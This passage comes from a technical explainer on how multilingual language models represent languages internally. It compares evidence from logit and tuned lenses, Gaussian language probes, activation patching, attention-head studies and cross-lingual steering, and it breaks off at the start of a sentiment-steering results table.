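
Nouns and verbs often had an English precursor. Prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Aya and Llama, the two models with the lowest overall rates. The split between content and function words is not strict, since the pronoun "they" also appeared in English in the Dutch example.

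The ranking of the models fits the idea that broader multilingual training reduces reliance on English. It does not fit an explanation based on tokenisation, because Gemma splits Mandarin words least and had the highest rate. But a comparison of four models that differ in many ways can't establish the cause, and language coverage doesn't predict the rates within Llama. They were 57% for French and 58% for German, which Llama officially supports, and 51% for Dutch and 55% for Mandarin, which it does not. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models rely more on English, but Mixtral-8x22B is smaller than Llama-3.1-70B only in the number of parameters it uses for each token, not in total.

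The measure may exaggerate the contrast between word types. French "du" means "of the", so no single English token matches it exactly, whereas "lac" clearly matches "lake". Lenient grading partly compensated for this. One of the worked examples given to GPT-4o accepts "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, cause the opposite problem, because the token could belong to either language. Schut and colleagues therefore reported them as a separate part of the total.

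Other evidence suggests that the contrast is real. Harrasse and colleagues traced which internal features contribute to a prediction in the small models they had trained. To complete "It was a piece", which calls for a preposition, the models relied on groups of features specific to the language. To complete "I prefer drinking tea to drinking", which calls for a content word, they used middle-layer groups active across all five training languages. The pattern held even in a model whose training data was 90% English.

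Function words may skip the English step partly because the model predicts them in earlier layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked predicted words through the layers and found that function words and punctuation become the top-ranked prediction much earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives. The few preceding words often determine a function word, while a content word depends on the wider context, which the model processes in its middle layers. If a French "du" is already settled before those layers, there is little reason to expect an English equivalent to appear first.

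*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample. As the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 prepares to write a translation, English function words peak in the middle of the network. These may be generic guesses at how a sentence starts rather than precursors of particular words in the translation. Qian and Scherrer also found that the model's early bias towards English does not depend on what it is translating, which supports this reading. Gemma 3's predecessor had the highest rate of English routing in Schut and colleagues' comparison, so the model family may matter too.

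### Latin letters before other scripts

For languages with non-Latin scripts, the logit lens has also found an intermediate form other than English, the output word spelled in Latin letters. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) calls this latent romanisation. In one example from the paper, Llama-2-7B translated the French "porte" ("door") into the Hindi दरवाज़ा. Fragments of the romanised word, "darwaza", appeared on and off between layers 20 and 29 before the model settled on the Hindi script.

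They then searched systematically for romanised text in the last ten layers of Gemma-2-9B as it translated from English into seven languages. They counted a step as romanised if a matching fragment had a probability above 0.1. The effect appeared in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. They suggest Chinese is an exception because its characters don't spell out sounds and the models have seen relatively large amounts of Chinese.

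However, at any one layer, romanised fragments appeared in at most about 1% of cases when the model was producing the first piece of a word, and in up to about 20% when it was producing the last. English words were still the most common in the middle layers, so the typical order is an English word, then sometimes romanised fragments, then the native script. Saji and colleagues describe romanisation as a bridge between concepts and the output language, but the low rates fit better with the model sometimes coming close to a romanised form than with it always passing through one. Short fragments can also match by accident, although the researchers chose the 0.1 threshold to limit this.

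Latent romanisation is more common when the task is to change scripts. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had models transliterate Malayalam words into Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters, so neither the input nor the output was in Latin script. As Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger", "kaduva", into Devanagari, the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared between layers 20 and 40. Romanised fragments also appeared in the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B for all five target scripts, and more often than Saji and colleagues had found for translation, copying or cloze tasks. This may be because transliteration depends on how a word sounds, and Latin letters are the notation for sounds that these models have seen most.

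These findings complicate the anchoring claim, because "Kaduva" is in the dominant script but not the dominant language. Training data may pull a state towards whichever familiar form suits the task, which is an English word for tasks about meaning and Latin spelling for tasks about sound.

### Readable does not mean used

Similarity measurements and the logit lens can show what information a hidden state contains at each layer, but not whether later layers use it. In the toy example, the lens reads the state (2, 1) as "write" because its second coordinate is 1. If someone set that coordinate to zero halfway through the computation, the lens would give "write" and 写 equal scores. If the model could then no longer produce 写, its later layers needed the English component. If it still produced 写, they were using only the shared coordinate, and the lens had favoured English only because of where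 English words happen to lie. The original lens reading is the same in both cases. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applied the lens to three models with differing amounts of Japanese training, therefore treats its readings as suggestive, not causal.

In real models, too, the information that can be read from a hidden state can differ from the information the model uses. Qian and Scherrer used a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each hidden state as a combination of a small number of features. In the later layers, the features clearly distinguished closely related target languages, but changing the state there did not change which of those languages the model wrote in. The reverse was true of the earlier lean towards English. Adding a single direction to the state was enough to switch the output to English, but no set of the autoencoder's features could reproduce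 the effect.

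## Why different probes report different latent languages

Most of the evidence that English-dominated models pass through English comes from the logit lens, which may be biased towards English. Other probes of the same hidden states often point to the input language instead.

### Two lenses that can err in opposite directions

The logit lens applies the unembedding, which is trained on last-layer states, to earlier states as if the remaining layers added nothing. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every state, leaving it out shifts all the lens's readings in the same direction.

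*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measured this bias by averaging the logit lens's token probabilities over a large sample of text and comparing them with the model's average output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of two models from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits, even though one model was about 75 times the size of the other. The logit lens therefore gives some tokens far more probability on average than the model's output does.

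The measurement doesn't sort tokens by language, but the toy example from the first section shows what a bias towards English tokens would do. The state (2, 0) favours neither language and gives "write" and 写 a score of 2 each. If the lens adds 2 to the score of every English token, "write" gets a probability of 0.88. Such a bias would be a problem for the claim that the concept lies closest to English. But adding the same amount to every English score could not explain why "flower" scores higher than thousands of other English words when the answer is 花, so the state must contain information about the right concept.

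The tuned lens corrects each layer's states before decoding them, using a learned matrix *A* and a learned vector *b*:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*A h* + *b*)

Training adjusts *A* and *b* to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. This removes most of the bias, and the tuned lens also gives better predictions on BLOOM, where the logit lens fails. The tuned lens seems to use much of the same information as the model. Removing the directions that influenced the lens most also tended to change the model's own output a lot.

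The tuned lens can hide a latent language because it is trained to match the model's final output. If a model represents "flower" in an intermediate layer before outputting 花, training rewards a correction that turns "flower" into 花. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it would "optimize away" the intermediate step they were looking for.

### A Gaussian for each language

A third kind of probe doesn't use the model's vocabulary. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared each hidden state with the states that typically occur when a model reads each language. They ran 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages through two multilingual models, a small BLOOM model and mGPT, and collected a state for every word at every layer. They compressed the states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions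 along which the data varies most, and kept enough directions to cover 98% of the variance. They then fitted a separate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution defined by its centre and spread, to each language's states.

If *f*(*h* | *L*) is the density of language *L*'s Gaussian at the state *h*, and all languages are equally likely beforehand, the probability of *L* is

*p*(*L* | *h*) = *f*(*h* | *L*) / Σ *f*(*h* | *K*)

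where the sum runs over all nine languages. A language's dominance score is the average probability it receives for words from the other eight. If the models worked in English, English should score far above the rest. It scored about 0.10 in the middle layers of both models, much like most other languages. The highest score was for Hindi, which reached 0.20 in mGPT. The words that the probe placed most firmly in another language were mainly punctuation marks and names, and for English and French also loanwords such as "club".

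Shani and Basirat conclude that the middle layers contain shared and language-specific spaces and that the models do not translate into a dominant language. This doesn't contradict the results on Llama-2, because English makes up only about 30% of BLOOM's training data. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because they reflect the probe's uncertainty about the language as much as the absence of a dominant one. Shani and Basirat take a score of 0.1 to mean that each language dominates about 10% of the words of the others, but a probe that could not tell the nine languages apart would give each of them 1/9, or 0.11. In BLOOM's tenth layer the nine scores add up to 0.90, which implies that a word's own language received a probability of only about 20% on average. The probe still did better than chance in BLOOM's middle layers, where it gave the correct language the highest probability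 for over 40% of the words in every language.

The compression step may be the cause. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested the method on 21 models. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, just two directions accounted for 98% of the variance at the layer where the Gaussians overlapped most. At such layers, the Gaussians overlapped because the compression had discarded the information that distinguishes the languages. A classifier that used only the directions kept by the compression identified the language no better than chance, while one that used only the discarded directions was right 96–99% of the time.

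The method can also miss sharing. In the multilingual model XGLM-4.5B, the compression keeps 1,702 directions, and only 3% of tokens fit another language's Gaussian better than their own. Yet XGLM transfers tasks from English to other languages almost as well as BLOOM-7.1B, for which the figure is 79%. Holmström and colleagues prefer a measure that uses the whole state and checks how often its five nearest neighbours come from other languages. Across the 21 models, this measure had a correlation of 0.90 with transfer. This is evidence for the sharing claim, but the measure does not identify a dominant language.

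### One state, three readings

Probes can disagree even when each works as intended. Suppose the unfinished Chinese sentence "This paper is so hard to" produces the middle-layer state (2, 1, 1). The first two coordinates represent meaning and the language of the next word, as before. The third depends on the language of the input and does not affect either word's score. Suppose also that states from Chinese text centre on (2, 1, 2) and states from English text on (2, 1, −2), each with a variance of 1 in every direction.

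The logit lens still assigns the state to English with a probability of 0.88. The state's squared distance is 1 from the Gaussian probe's Chinese centre and 9 from its English centre. The Chinese density is e⁴, or about 55, times the English density, so the probe assigns the state to Chinese with a probability of 0.98. A tuned lens could learn to subtract twice the third coordinate from the second, because doing so predicts the final output. This would change the state to (2, −1, 1), which gives 写 a probability of 0.88.

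The Gaussian result is not evidence against a lean towards English words. The centre for Chinese text, (2, 1, 2), also leans towards "write". Each Gaussian is centred on its own language's states, so if the states of every language shift towards English words together, the Gaussians shift with them. The probe responds only to differences between languages, so it favours the input language as long as any consistent difference remains. But if the third coordinate contributed less than 2% of the variance, the compression could remove it and leave the probe with a 50–50 split.

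### The probes compared across models

Bayazit and colleagues applied all three probes to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. For tasks with a known answer, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin that answer in each language. For ordinary text, they generated short continuations from intermediate layers and passed them to a language identifier. For the Gaussian probe, they used the same 98% cut-off as Shani and Basirat.

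Each probe assigns a probability *q* to every candidate language, and four measures summarise the results:

- Entropy, −Σ *q* log *q*, is high when the probability is spread over many languages.
- Dominance is the largest *q*.
- The pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the most probable language is not the language of the task.
- Agreement is the share of prompts for which two probes give the same most probable language.

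In the toy example, the logit lens reading counts as a pivot to English, with an entropy of 0.53 bits and a dominance of 0.88. The Gaussian probe reading does not count as a pivot, with an entropy of 0.13 bits and a dominance of 0.98, and agreement between the two probes is zero.

When Llama-2-7B translated between languages other than English, the logit lens often gave English words a relatively high probability. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, an open model trained on many languages, where the target language also became dominant earlier. This supports the idea that broader multilingual training weakens the anchoring to English.

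The choice of probe strongly affected the results on exam questions in ten languages other than English. The logit lens gave English more probability than it had in the translation test, while the tuned lens and the Gaussian probe favoured the language of the question. The gap was especially clear in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1, between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. Part of the increase in English may come from how the tests count it. The translation test counts only the correct English word, but free continuations count any English token, so a general bias towards English tokens raises the English total more.

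Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens partly replaces the intermediate language with the final one, as Wendler and colleagues had warned. If so, the tuned lens's agreement with the Gaussian probe does not independently confirm that the middle layers work in the input language.

The Gaussian probe's results also varied widely between models:

| Model | Accuracy on multilingual exam questions | Dominance across the layers | Pivots |
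|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | drops near the start, then recovers | to English and to other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 34% | high almost throughout | few confident ones |
| Aya-23-8B | 40% | drops near the start, then recovers | temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53% | low until the late layers | almost all to languages other than English |

Multilingual ability alone doesn't explain these patterns, since Llama-2 and OLMo-2 both score low on the exam questions but have quite different probe results. The subject of the questions made little difference. Low dominance in Apertus could mean that its languages really mix, or that the compression removed what separates them. Holmström and colleagues tested none of these four models, so the question is open.

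The probes' results also change at different times during training, based on ten checkpoints each from OLMo-2 and Apertus, covering about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. In OLMo-2, dominance was high under the Gaussian probe from the first checkpoint, but under the logit lens it settled only over the first 20–30% of training. Confident pivots, in which another language receives a probability of at least 0.6, stayed rare under the Gaussian probe but were moderately common under the logit lens and slowly increased. In Apertus, the results of both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9. Agreement between the probes remained low throughout training in both models, especially Apertus.

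Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, to push the readings towards English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. They found little systematic shift, and instruction tuning changed the readings much less overall than pretraining did.

### Language identity throughout the network

Simple classifiers can identify the input language at almost every depth. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear classifiers at all 268 layers of six models to distinguish English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German from the state at a sentence's last token. Accuracy rose from about 20%, the level expected by chance, before the first layer to 93–100% after it, depending on the model. Averaged over the layers, it was 93–96% in five models and 86% in the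 sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, where it was lowest for Chinese.

Kim and Lee also compared the classifier's direction for each language with the model's token vectors. Of the tokens closest to the Chinese direction, only 16% were Chinese in models trained on a substantial amount of Chinese, and 4% in English-centred models. This difference may reflect how many Chinese tokens each vocabulary contains. But the low percentages suggest that the directions that separate languages inside the model mostly differ from those of the languages' token vectors, which would help explain why the probes disagree.

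The same persistence appears with many more languages. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained classifiers to distinguish about 200 languages from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.88 and 0.91 at all 16 layers. In layer 8, at least 98% of the Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of the same sentences lay closest to their own language's average. Martins and Dunn averaged the states of all tokens in a sentence, so distinctive words probably made the task easier than it would be from a single token's state.

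Language information is also hard to remove. *Beyond Accuracy* estimated the main directions along which translations of the same maths problem differ and deleted them from the hidden states. In three of four models, a language classifier trained before the deletion fell to 24–36% accuracy at the layers examined most closely. A new classifier trained on the edited states still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

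These results are evidence against the idea that a Chinese input becomes indistinguishable from an English one in the middle layers. They are still compatible with a shared space, because a hidden state can combine a shared meaning with a language offset, as in mBERT. A model that has to answer in Chinese must also retain some information about the output language, whatever language or concept space its middle layers use.

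Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe is right, because there is no independent way to check a model's latent language. Their results make it hard to defend the strong anchoring claim that a model "works in English". But the narrower claim still holds that, in Llama-2's middle layers, the logit lens gives the English word for the right concept a higher probability than its equivalents in other languages. The disagreement between probes doesn't affect the claim that languages share a representation space, because Chinese and English states can match in meaning whichever language a probe assigns them to.

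The logit lens also doesn't test whether the model uses the representations it decodes. Activation patching tests this by copying hidden states from one run of a model into another, and it doesn't depend on decoding a middle layer. Qian and Scherrer found that both methods show an early lean towards English in the middle layers of Gemma 3, and the patching result held in two other models.

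## Activation patching: changing the concept without changing the language

In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on a source prompt and saves the hidden state at one position and layer. The researcher then runs the same model on a target prompt, overwrites the state at a matching position and the same layer *j* with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation:

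*h*(target, layer *j*) ← *h*(source, layer *j*)

The researcher changes nothing else, so any difference from the model's ordinary output on the target prompt must come from the copied state.

Dumas and colleagues used this method to find out when Llama-2-7B determines the output language and the concept in a translation. In their main example, the source prompt asks for the German word "Buch" ("book") in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word "citron" ("lemon") in Chinese. Each prompt starts with five example translations and stops at the quotation mark that opens the answer. The prompts differ in concept, input language and output language, so the answer shows what the copied state supplied. The model could answer 柠檬 (lemon in Chinese), "limone" (lemon in Italian), "libro" (book in Italian) or 书 (book in Chinese).

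### From lemon to book, layer by layer

Dumas and colleagues copied the state at the final quotation mark, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts like this one. The favoured answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Favoured answer | What the copied state supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon in Chinese) | neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon in Italian) | output language |
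| about 16–31 | "libro" (book in Italian) | output language and concept |

The patch overwrites only the last position, so later layers can still read the original states of "citron" and the five French–Chinese examples. At layer 5, the copied state contains neither the language nor the concept, so later layers take both from the target prompt and the answer is 柠檬. At layer 14, the copied state specifies Italian but not yet "book", so later layers take the concept from "citron" and express it in Italian. By layer 20, the copied state contains both, and nothing from the target prompt changes the answer.

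The result therefore suggests that Llama-2-7B determines the output language before the concept. If it determined the concept first, patches in the middle range would have produced 书, but 书 did not appear.

In a control experiment, Dumas and colleagues kept the layout of the source prompt but filled it with random words in random languages, so there was no consistent task to copy. Patching from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 did not lower the model's accuracy on the target translation. Through layer 11, the state at the quotation mark seems to contain little more than the information that an answer starts there.

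The order is less clear in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The "lemon in Italian" stage was smaller in these models, which suggests that they compute the language and the concept at more similar depths.

Dumas and colleagues scored each answer by summing the first-token probabilities of all its accepted translations. For "shop" in French, they counted "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce". They excluded pairs of prompts in which two of the possible answers shared a first token, but a first token can still belong to an unrelated word. *When Meanings Meet* scores complete words for this reason, giving "organ" and "organizer" as an example.

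### Averaging a concept over languages

Two accounts fit these results. The model may represent concepts independently of language and combine the concept with the output language at the end. Or it may always entangle a concept with its language, so that it represents the German "Buch" rather than BOOK in general and needs a separate mechanism to translate between each pair of languages.

Dumas and colleagues first checked that they could produce the missing answer, 书 ("book" in Chinese). They replaced the state at the last token of "citron" with the state from the last token of "Buch". The concept reaches the final position over several layers, roughly 16 to 20, so they replaced the state at the starting layer and every layer after it. The model then gave 书 a high probability, if the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier. This changes the concept without changing the language, but both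 accounts predict it, because a German–Chinese translation mechanism could also produce 书.

To separate the accounts, they averaged the concept's states over several languages. Suppose that concept and language are independent, and that the state for concept *C* in language *ℓ* is a sum *z*(*C*) + *z*(*ℓ*), as in the additive picture of encoders. The average over *k* languages is then

(1/*k*) Σ [*z*(*C*) + *z*(*ℓᵢ*)] = *z*(*C*) + (1/*k*) Σ *z*(*ℓᵢ*)

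The concept part keeps its full strength, and only the language parts blend together. The model should still be able to translate the concept.

If concept and language are entangled, there is no common *z*(*C*) for averaging to preserve. Suppose the German "Buch" has the state (3, 0, 0), the Dutch "boek" (0, 3, 0) and the Russian "книга" (0, 0, 3). Their average is (1, 1, 1). A German–Chinese mechanism that reads only the first coordinate would receive a third of its usual signal, and the Dutch and Russian components might interfere with it, so translation should get worse.

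The source prompts asked for translations from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The target prompt still asked for a translation from French to Chinese. The averaged state made the correct Chinese word more probable than the state from a single language had. The same improvement occurred in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

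Dumas and colleagues compare the benefit of averaging across languages to a majority vote. The model may represent a concept poorly in one language, but its errors will differ between languages and partly cancel out. Averaging over different sets of German–Italian examples brought no improvement, so the benefit comes from combining languages rather than from averaging itself.

One weakness of the main test is that Chinese was both one of the averaged input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word that the model had to produce. This overlap probably doesn't explain the result, because *When Meanings Meet* excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from its averages, and the patched translations were still at least as accurate as ordinary ones for most language pairs.

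#### Definitions from an averaged state

A single-word answer is a narrow test of whether a state represents a concept, so Dumas and colleagues also tested the model on writing definitions. Their prompts list words with their definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and end with a new word. The researchers replaced that word's states with the average for a different concept and let the model continue the text.

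A separate model measured how similar in meaning each definition was to reference definitions of the concept. Definitions generated from patched states scored about as well as those from ordinary prompts, or better, and averaging the states over several languages worked slightly better than using one. Scores were similar whether the averaged states came from translation prompts or definition prompts. This suggests that the language model represents a concept similarly in both tasks, which a mechanism specialised for translation would not explain.

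These experiments used 200 picturable words from a basic English vocabulary, most of which have close equivalents in other languages. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. Representations of concepts like these, or of abstract ones, may be less shared across languages.

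#### What the average can and cannot separate

Some of the improvement may come from choosing the most common sense of an ambiguous word. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", but few other languages use one word for both. Averaging over other languages therefore removes the ambiguity, and *When Meanings Meet* found that this changed the model's English translation from "avocado" to "attorney". This casts more doubt on whether averaging makes the model better at translating than on whether the languages share a representation, because the model still has to recover the most common sense from the languages' combined states.

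Successful averaging is good evidence that later layers can read something common to the languages but, as with other interventions, a narrow overlap is enough for it to work. In the entangled example above, suppose that a later layer adds up the three coordinates. It gets 3 from "Buch", "boek" and the average alike. The average works perfectly, even though the states for "Buch" and "boek" have a cosine similarity of 0. The two states share the component (1, 1, 1), which makes up a third of each state's squared length.

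The model may also never produce anything like an averaged state in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed how such a state can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. They built a small network that assigns a state to class A if the total output of three units is positive. Ordinary class A states activate the first or second unit, and no ordinary state of either class activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B state moved it into class A, as expected, but only by activating the third unit. The experiment therefore appears to confirm a mechanism that the network does not use.

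In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways of this kind in pretrained language models. When these pathways were present during the training of a method that learns which part of a state to replace, they dominated 81–100% of the method's successes on a task about gender. Dumas and colleagues did not optimise their patches in this way. An accidental pathway can also flip a choice between two classes much more easily than it can supply the right Chinese noun for dozens of concepts. Hidden pathways are therefore unlikely to explain the main result, though they could contribute to the modest gain from averaging.

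#### Large differences between languages

Patching works much better for some languages than for others. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) tested small bilingual models with 24 layers and 1.3 billion parameters. They saved a word's states from a prompt to copy that word, inserted them into a prompt to translate a different word, and counted only exact matches.

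In the models without the paper's new training method, the state for a Hindi word produced the right English word in 52.7% of cases, and the state for a Japanese word did so in 39.8%. In the other direction, English states produced the right Japanese word in 18.6% of cases and the right Bengali word in 5.4%. These figures are averages over patches starting at layers 0 to 14. When patching started later, the success rate fell to near zero for most models and directions.

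Patching can have a low success rate even if the languages share a representation, because the model must also be able to write the word. For example, it might represent "cat" in a shared space but often misspell the Bengali word. Low rates are therefore hard to interpret, but higher rates are clearer evidence that the model can express the same state in another language.

### Language, task and answer

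Factual recall seems at first to follow the opposite order from translation. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "France's capital is", which give a subject (France) and a relation (capital) and leave the model to supply the object (Paris). In XGLM and EuroLLM, two multilingual text generators, they copied the last-token state from English prompts into prompts in other languages.

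For example, they paired the English prompt above with a Spanish one, "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). Patching the middle layers often produced the equivalent of "París", the capital's name in Spanish. The copied state therefore supplied the relation between a country and its capital, but not yet the output language.

With another Spanish prompt, "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"), patches at somewhat later layers often produced "Berlin", the English spelling, instead of the Spanish "Berlín". The copied state set the output language to English, but the model still took the subject, Germany, from the Spanish prompt. The last-token state contained the answer itself only after this stage.

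So the model determines the relation first, then the language, then the answer. Fierro and colleagues and Dumas and colleagues both contrast this with translation, where language comes before concept. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in both tasks the model determines the output language before the answer. The relation is closer to an instruction than to an answer. An instruction such as "name the capital" can be carried out in any language, while a translation instruction such as "translate into Italian" already includes the language.

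The "Berlin" result also supports the sharing and causal-use claims. The instruction came from an English prompt, but the model could apply it to the Spanish word "Alemania". This would be difficult if the model represented countries in unrelated ways in the two languages. But Fierro and colleagues always used English as the source, so they did not test whether instructions from other languages transfer equally well.

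The order may depend on the architecture. In mT5, which has a separate encoder and decoder, relation and language reached the last token at about the same depth. Fierro and colleagues suggest this is because every decoder layer can access the same finished encoder states. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the states of earlier words are still changing from layer to layer, so it makes sense to collect each kind of information when it becomes available.

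Experiments with whole sentences complicate the order further. Qian and Scherrer chose sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one language direction and badly in another. They copied the last-token state from the successful run into the unsuccessful one. As controls, they used the state from a different sentence and the average state over many sentences.

When the successful run was a translation into English, the controls switched the output to English at layer 16 as often as the matching state did, so the early lean towards English can't depend on content. Content mattered from layer 17, most clearly in a reading test with four answer options. Copying the state from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying it from a different question never gave accuracy much above chance.

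But the early switch worked mainly for English and other widely used languages in Latin script. For most other target languages, patching changed the language only at layers 22 to 24, well after it changed the content. Even then, it produced the new language in at most 44% of outputs when the two targets were Khmer and Chinese, and 12% when they were Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk. The Italian result in Llama-2-7B fits the early pattern, but "language before concept" is too simple as a general rule, because a less common output language may be determined only after the content.

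Qian and Scherrer changed the state at one position and one layer at a time. Other positions still held information about the original target language, which later layers could have used to restore it. The late effect is therefore good evidence that the last-token state alone does not determine the output language, but weak evidence that the language is still undetermined at layer 17.

### Attention heads that copy concepts

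The patches described so far replace whole hidden states. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that copy concepts from one position to another. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier positions to the current one.

Feucht and colleagues' method relies on words with several tokens, such as "waxwing", a bird whose name might be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The model sees a sequence ending in this word and then starts to repeat the sequence. Just before the word returns, some heads raise the probability of both "w" as the next token and "ax" as the one after it, which suggests that they copy the whole word at once. The researchers call these concept induction heads, and distinguish them from token induction heads, which copy only the next token.

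They then patched the outputs of the 80 strongest concept heads in Llama-2-7B from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one. If the Spanish word meant "child", the model now wrote the Chinese word for "child". The researchers let the model write up to ten tokens and compared its output with complete translations, so the result doesn't depend on matching only the first token.

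Patching another group, called function vector heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but not the concept. When Feucht and colleagues copied the heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the original German word into English instead of Russian. Concept and language can therefore be changed separately in attention heads too. The separation is incomplete, because the strongest concept head was also the strongest function vector head in both Llama models they studied.

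A similar division appears in sentence translation. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts containing example translations and disrupted the examples, either by putting the translations into a mixture of wrong languages or by replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then tested which heads, when patched with their average output from intact prompts, made the correct translation more probable again.

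In Gemma 3 12B, the attention heads that mattered for the target language were mostly different from those that mattered for matching the meaning. Of the heads in the top 5% for either, only 13% were in the top 5% for both. Each group stayed largely the same across 20 translation directions, all from or into English. Lasnier and colleagues averaged the outputs of the meaning-related heads over many different sentences, so those outputs seem to carry the instruction to preserve a sentence's meaning rather than the meaning itself. These heads are therefore closer to the relation in factual recall than to a concept such as BOOK.

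#### Whether the model needs the shared route

A successful patch shows that a model can use a shared representation, but not that all its processing depends on one. A model could translate "citron" directly from French to Chinese and still respond when a researcher inserts a shared concept state. To find out what the model normally relies on, researchers have to remove parts of its computation and see which tasks it then fails.

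Feucht and colleagues removed selected attention heads by replacing their outputs with their average on unrelated text. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Removing token heads damaged its ability to copy nonsense and left translation largely intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, because each group of heads was sufficient on its own. Successfully patching concept heads in an English copying task would therefore not show that the model needed them.

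The damage to translation is evidence that the model normally depends on the concept heads, and the patching result suggests that the information they carry is not specific to one language. However, the contrast between translation and copying was weaker for single-token words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that token heads may also help translate these words.

Lasnier and colleagues also removed the top 1% of language heads from Gemma 3 12B. When translating from English, the model could no longer write consistently in the target language and often mixed several languages in one sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote in English, but the translations got worse. The researchers attribute this difference to English being the model's default output language, which the language heads must override. This form of English dominance concerns the choice of output language, so the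 model's concepts need not themselves be English.

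## Steering a model in one language with vectors from another

Steering adds a vector that represents some property, such as positive sentiment, to a model's hidden state, whereas activation patching replaces the state with one from another run. If languages share a representation space and the model uses it, a vector built from English words should also change Spanish or Chinese output.

The usual recipe takes the hidden states for two contrasting inputs at one layer, subtracts one from the other, and adds the scaled result at the same layer while the model processes a new text:

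*v* = *h*("Good") − *h*("Bad")

*h*(text) ← *h*(text) + *γv*

The number *γ* sets how strongly the vector steers the model. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) relates this method to earlier work on image generation, where shifting a model's activations along one direction made the generated faces smile.

Subtracting one input's state from another's removes whatever the two states have in common, including the language. Suppose the first coordinate of a state represents good versus bad, and the second represents English versus Spanish. "Good" has the state (3, 4), "Bad" (−1, 4), "Bueno" (3, −4) and "Malo" (−1, −4). The English steering vector ("Good" minus "Bad") and the Spanish one ("Bueno" minus "Malo") are both (4, 0), so they work equally well. Yet "Good" is closer to "Bad" (cosine similarity 0.63) than to "Bueno" (−0.28). Successful transfer therefore shows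 that two languages represent a contrast in the same way, but their states may still be far apart.

### Sentiment in Spanish and Chinese

Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese product reviews, and steered its continuations towards positive or negative sentiment. They compared the English vector with "Bueno" minus "Malo" for Spanish and 好 minus 坏 for Chinese. They took the vectors from layer 17, about where the logit lens starts to favour English words, and added them at the start of the text with a strength of 5. They also told the model in the prompt that all the following text was in Spanish or Chinese, because otherwise it tended to switch to English.

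A simpler vector would be the difference between the unembedding rows for "Good" and "Bad". But word vectors are often aligned across languages, so this difference may resemble the one between "Bueno" and "Malo". Adding it could raise the score of "Bueno" directly, even if the middle layers shared no representations across languages. Wu and colleagues used hidden states to avoid this problem, which reduces it but doesn't eliminate it, because a state at layer 17 can also point partly towards particular words.

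Three other models scored the continuations. One rated sentiment, with higher scores for more positive text. Another measured perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable and so, roughly, more fluent. The third measured relevance, as the similarity between the continuation and the beginning of the text. These are averages over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs for sentiment:

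| Text | Steering | Language of vector | Sentiment | Perplexity | Relevance |
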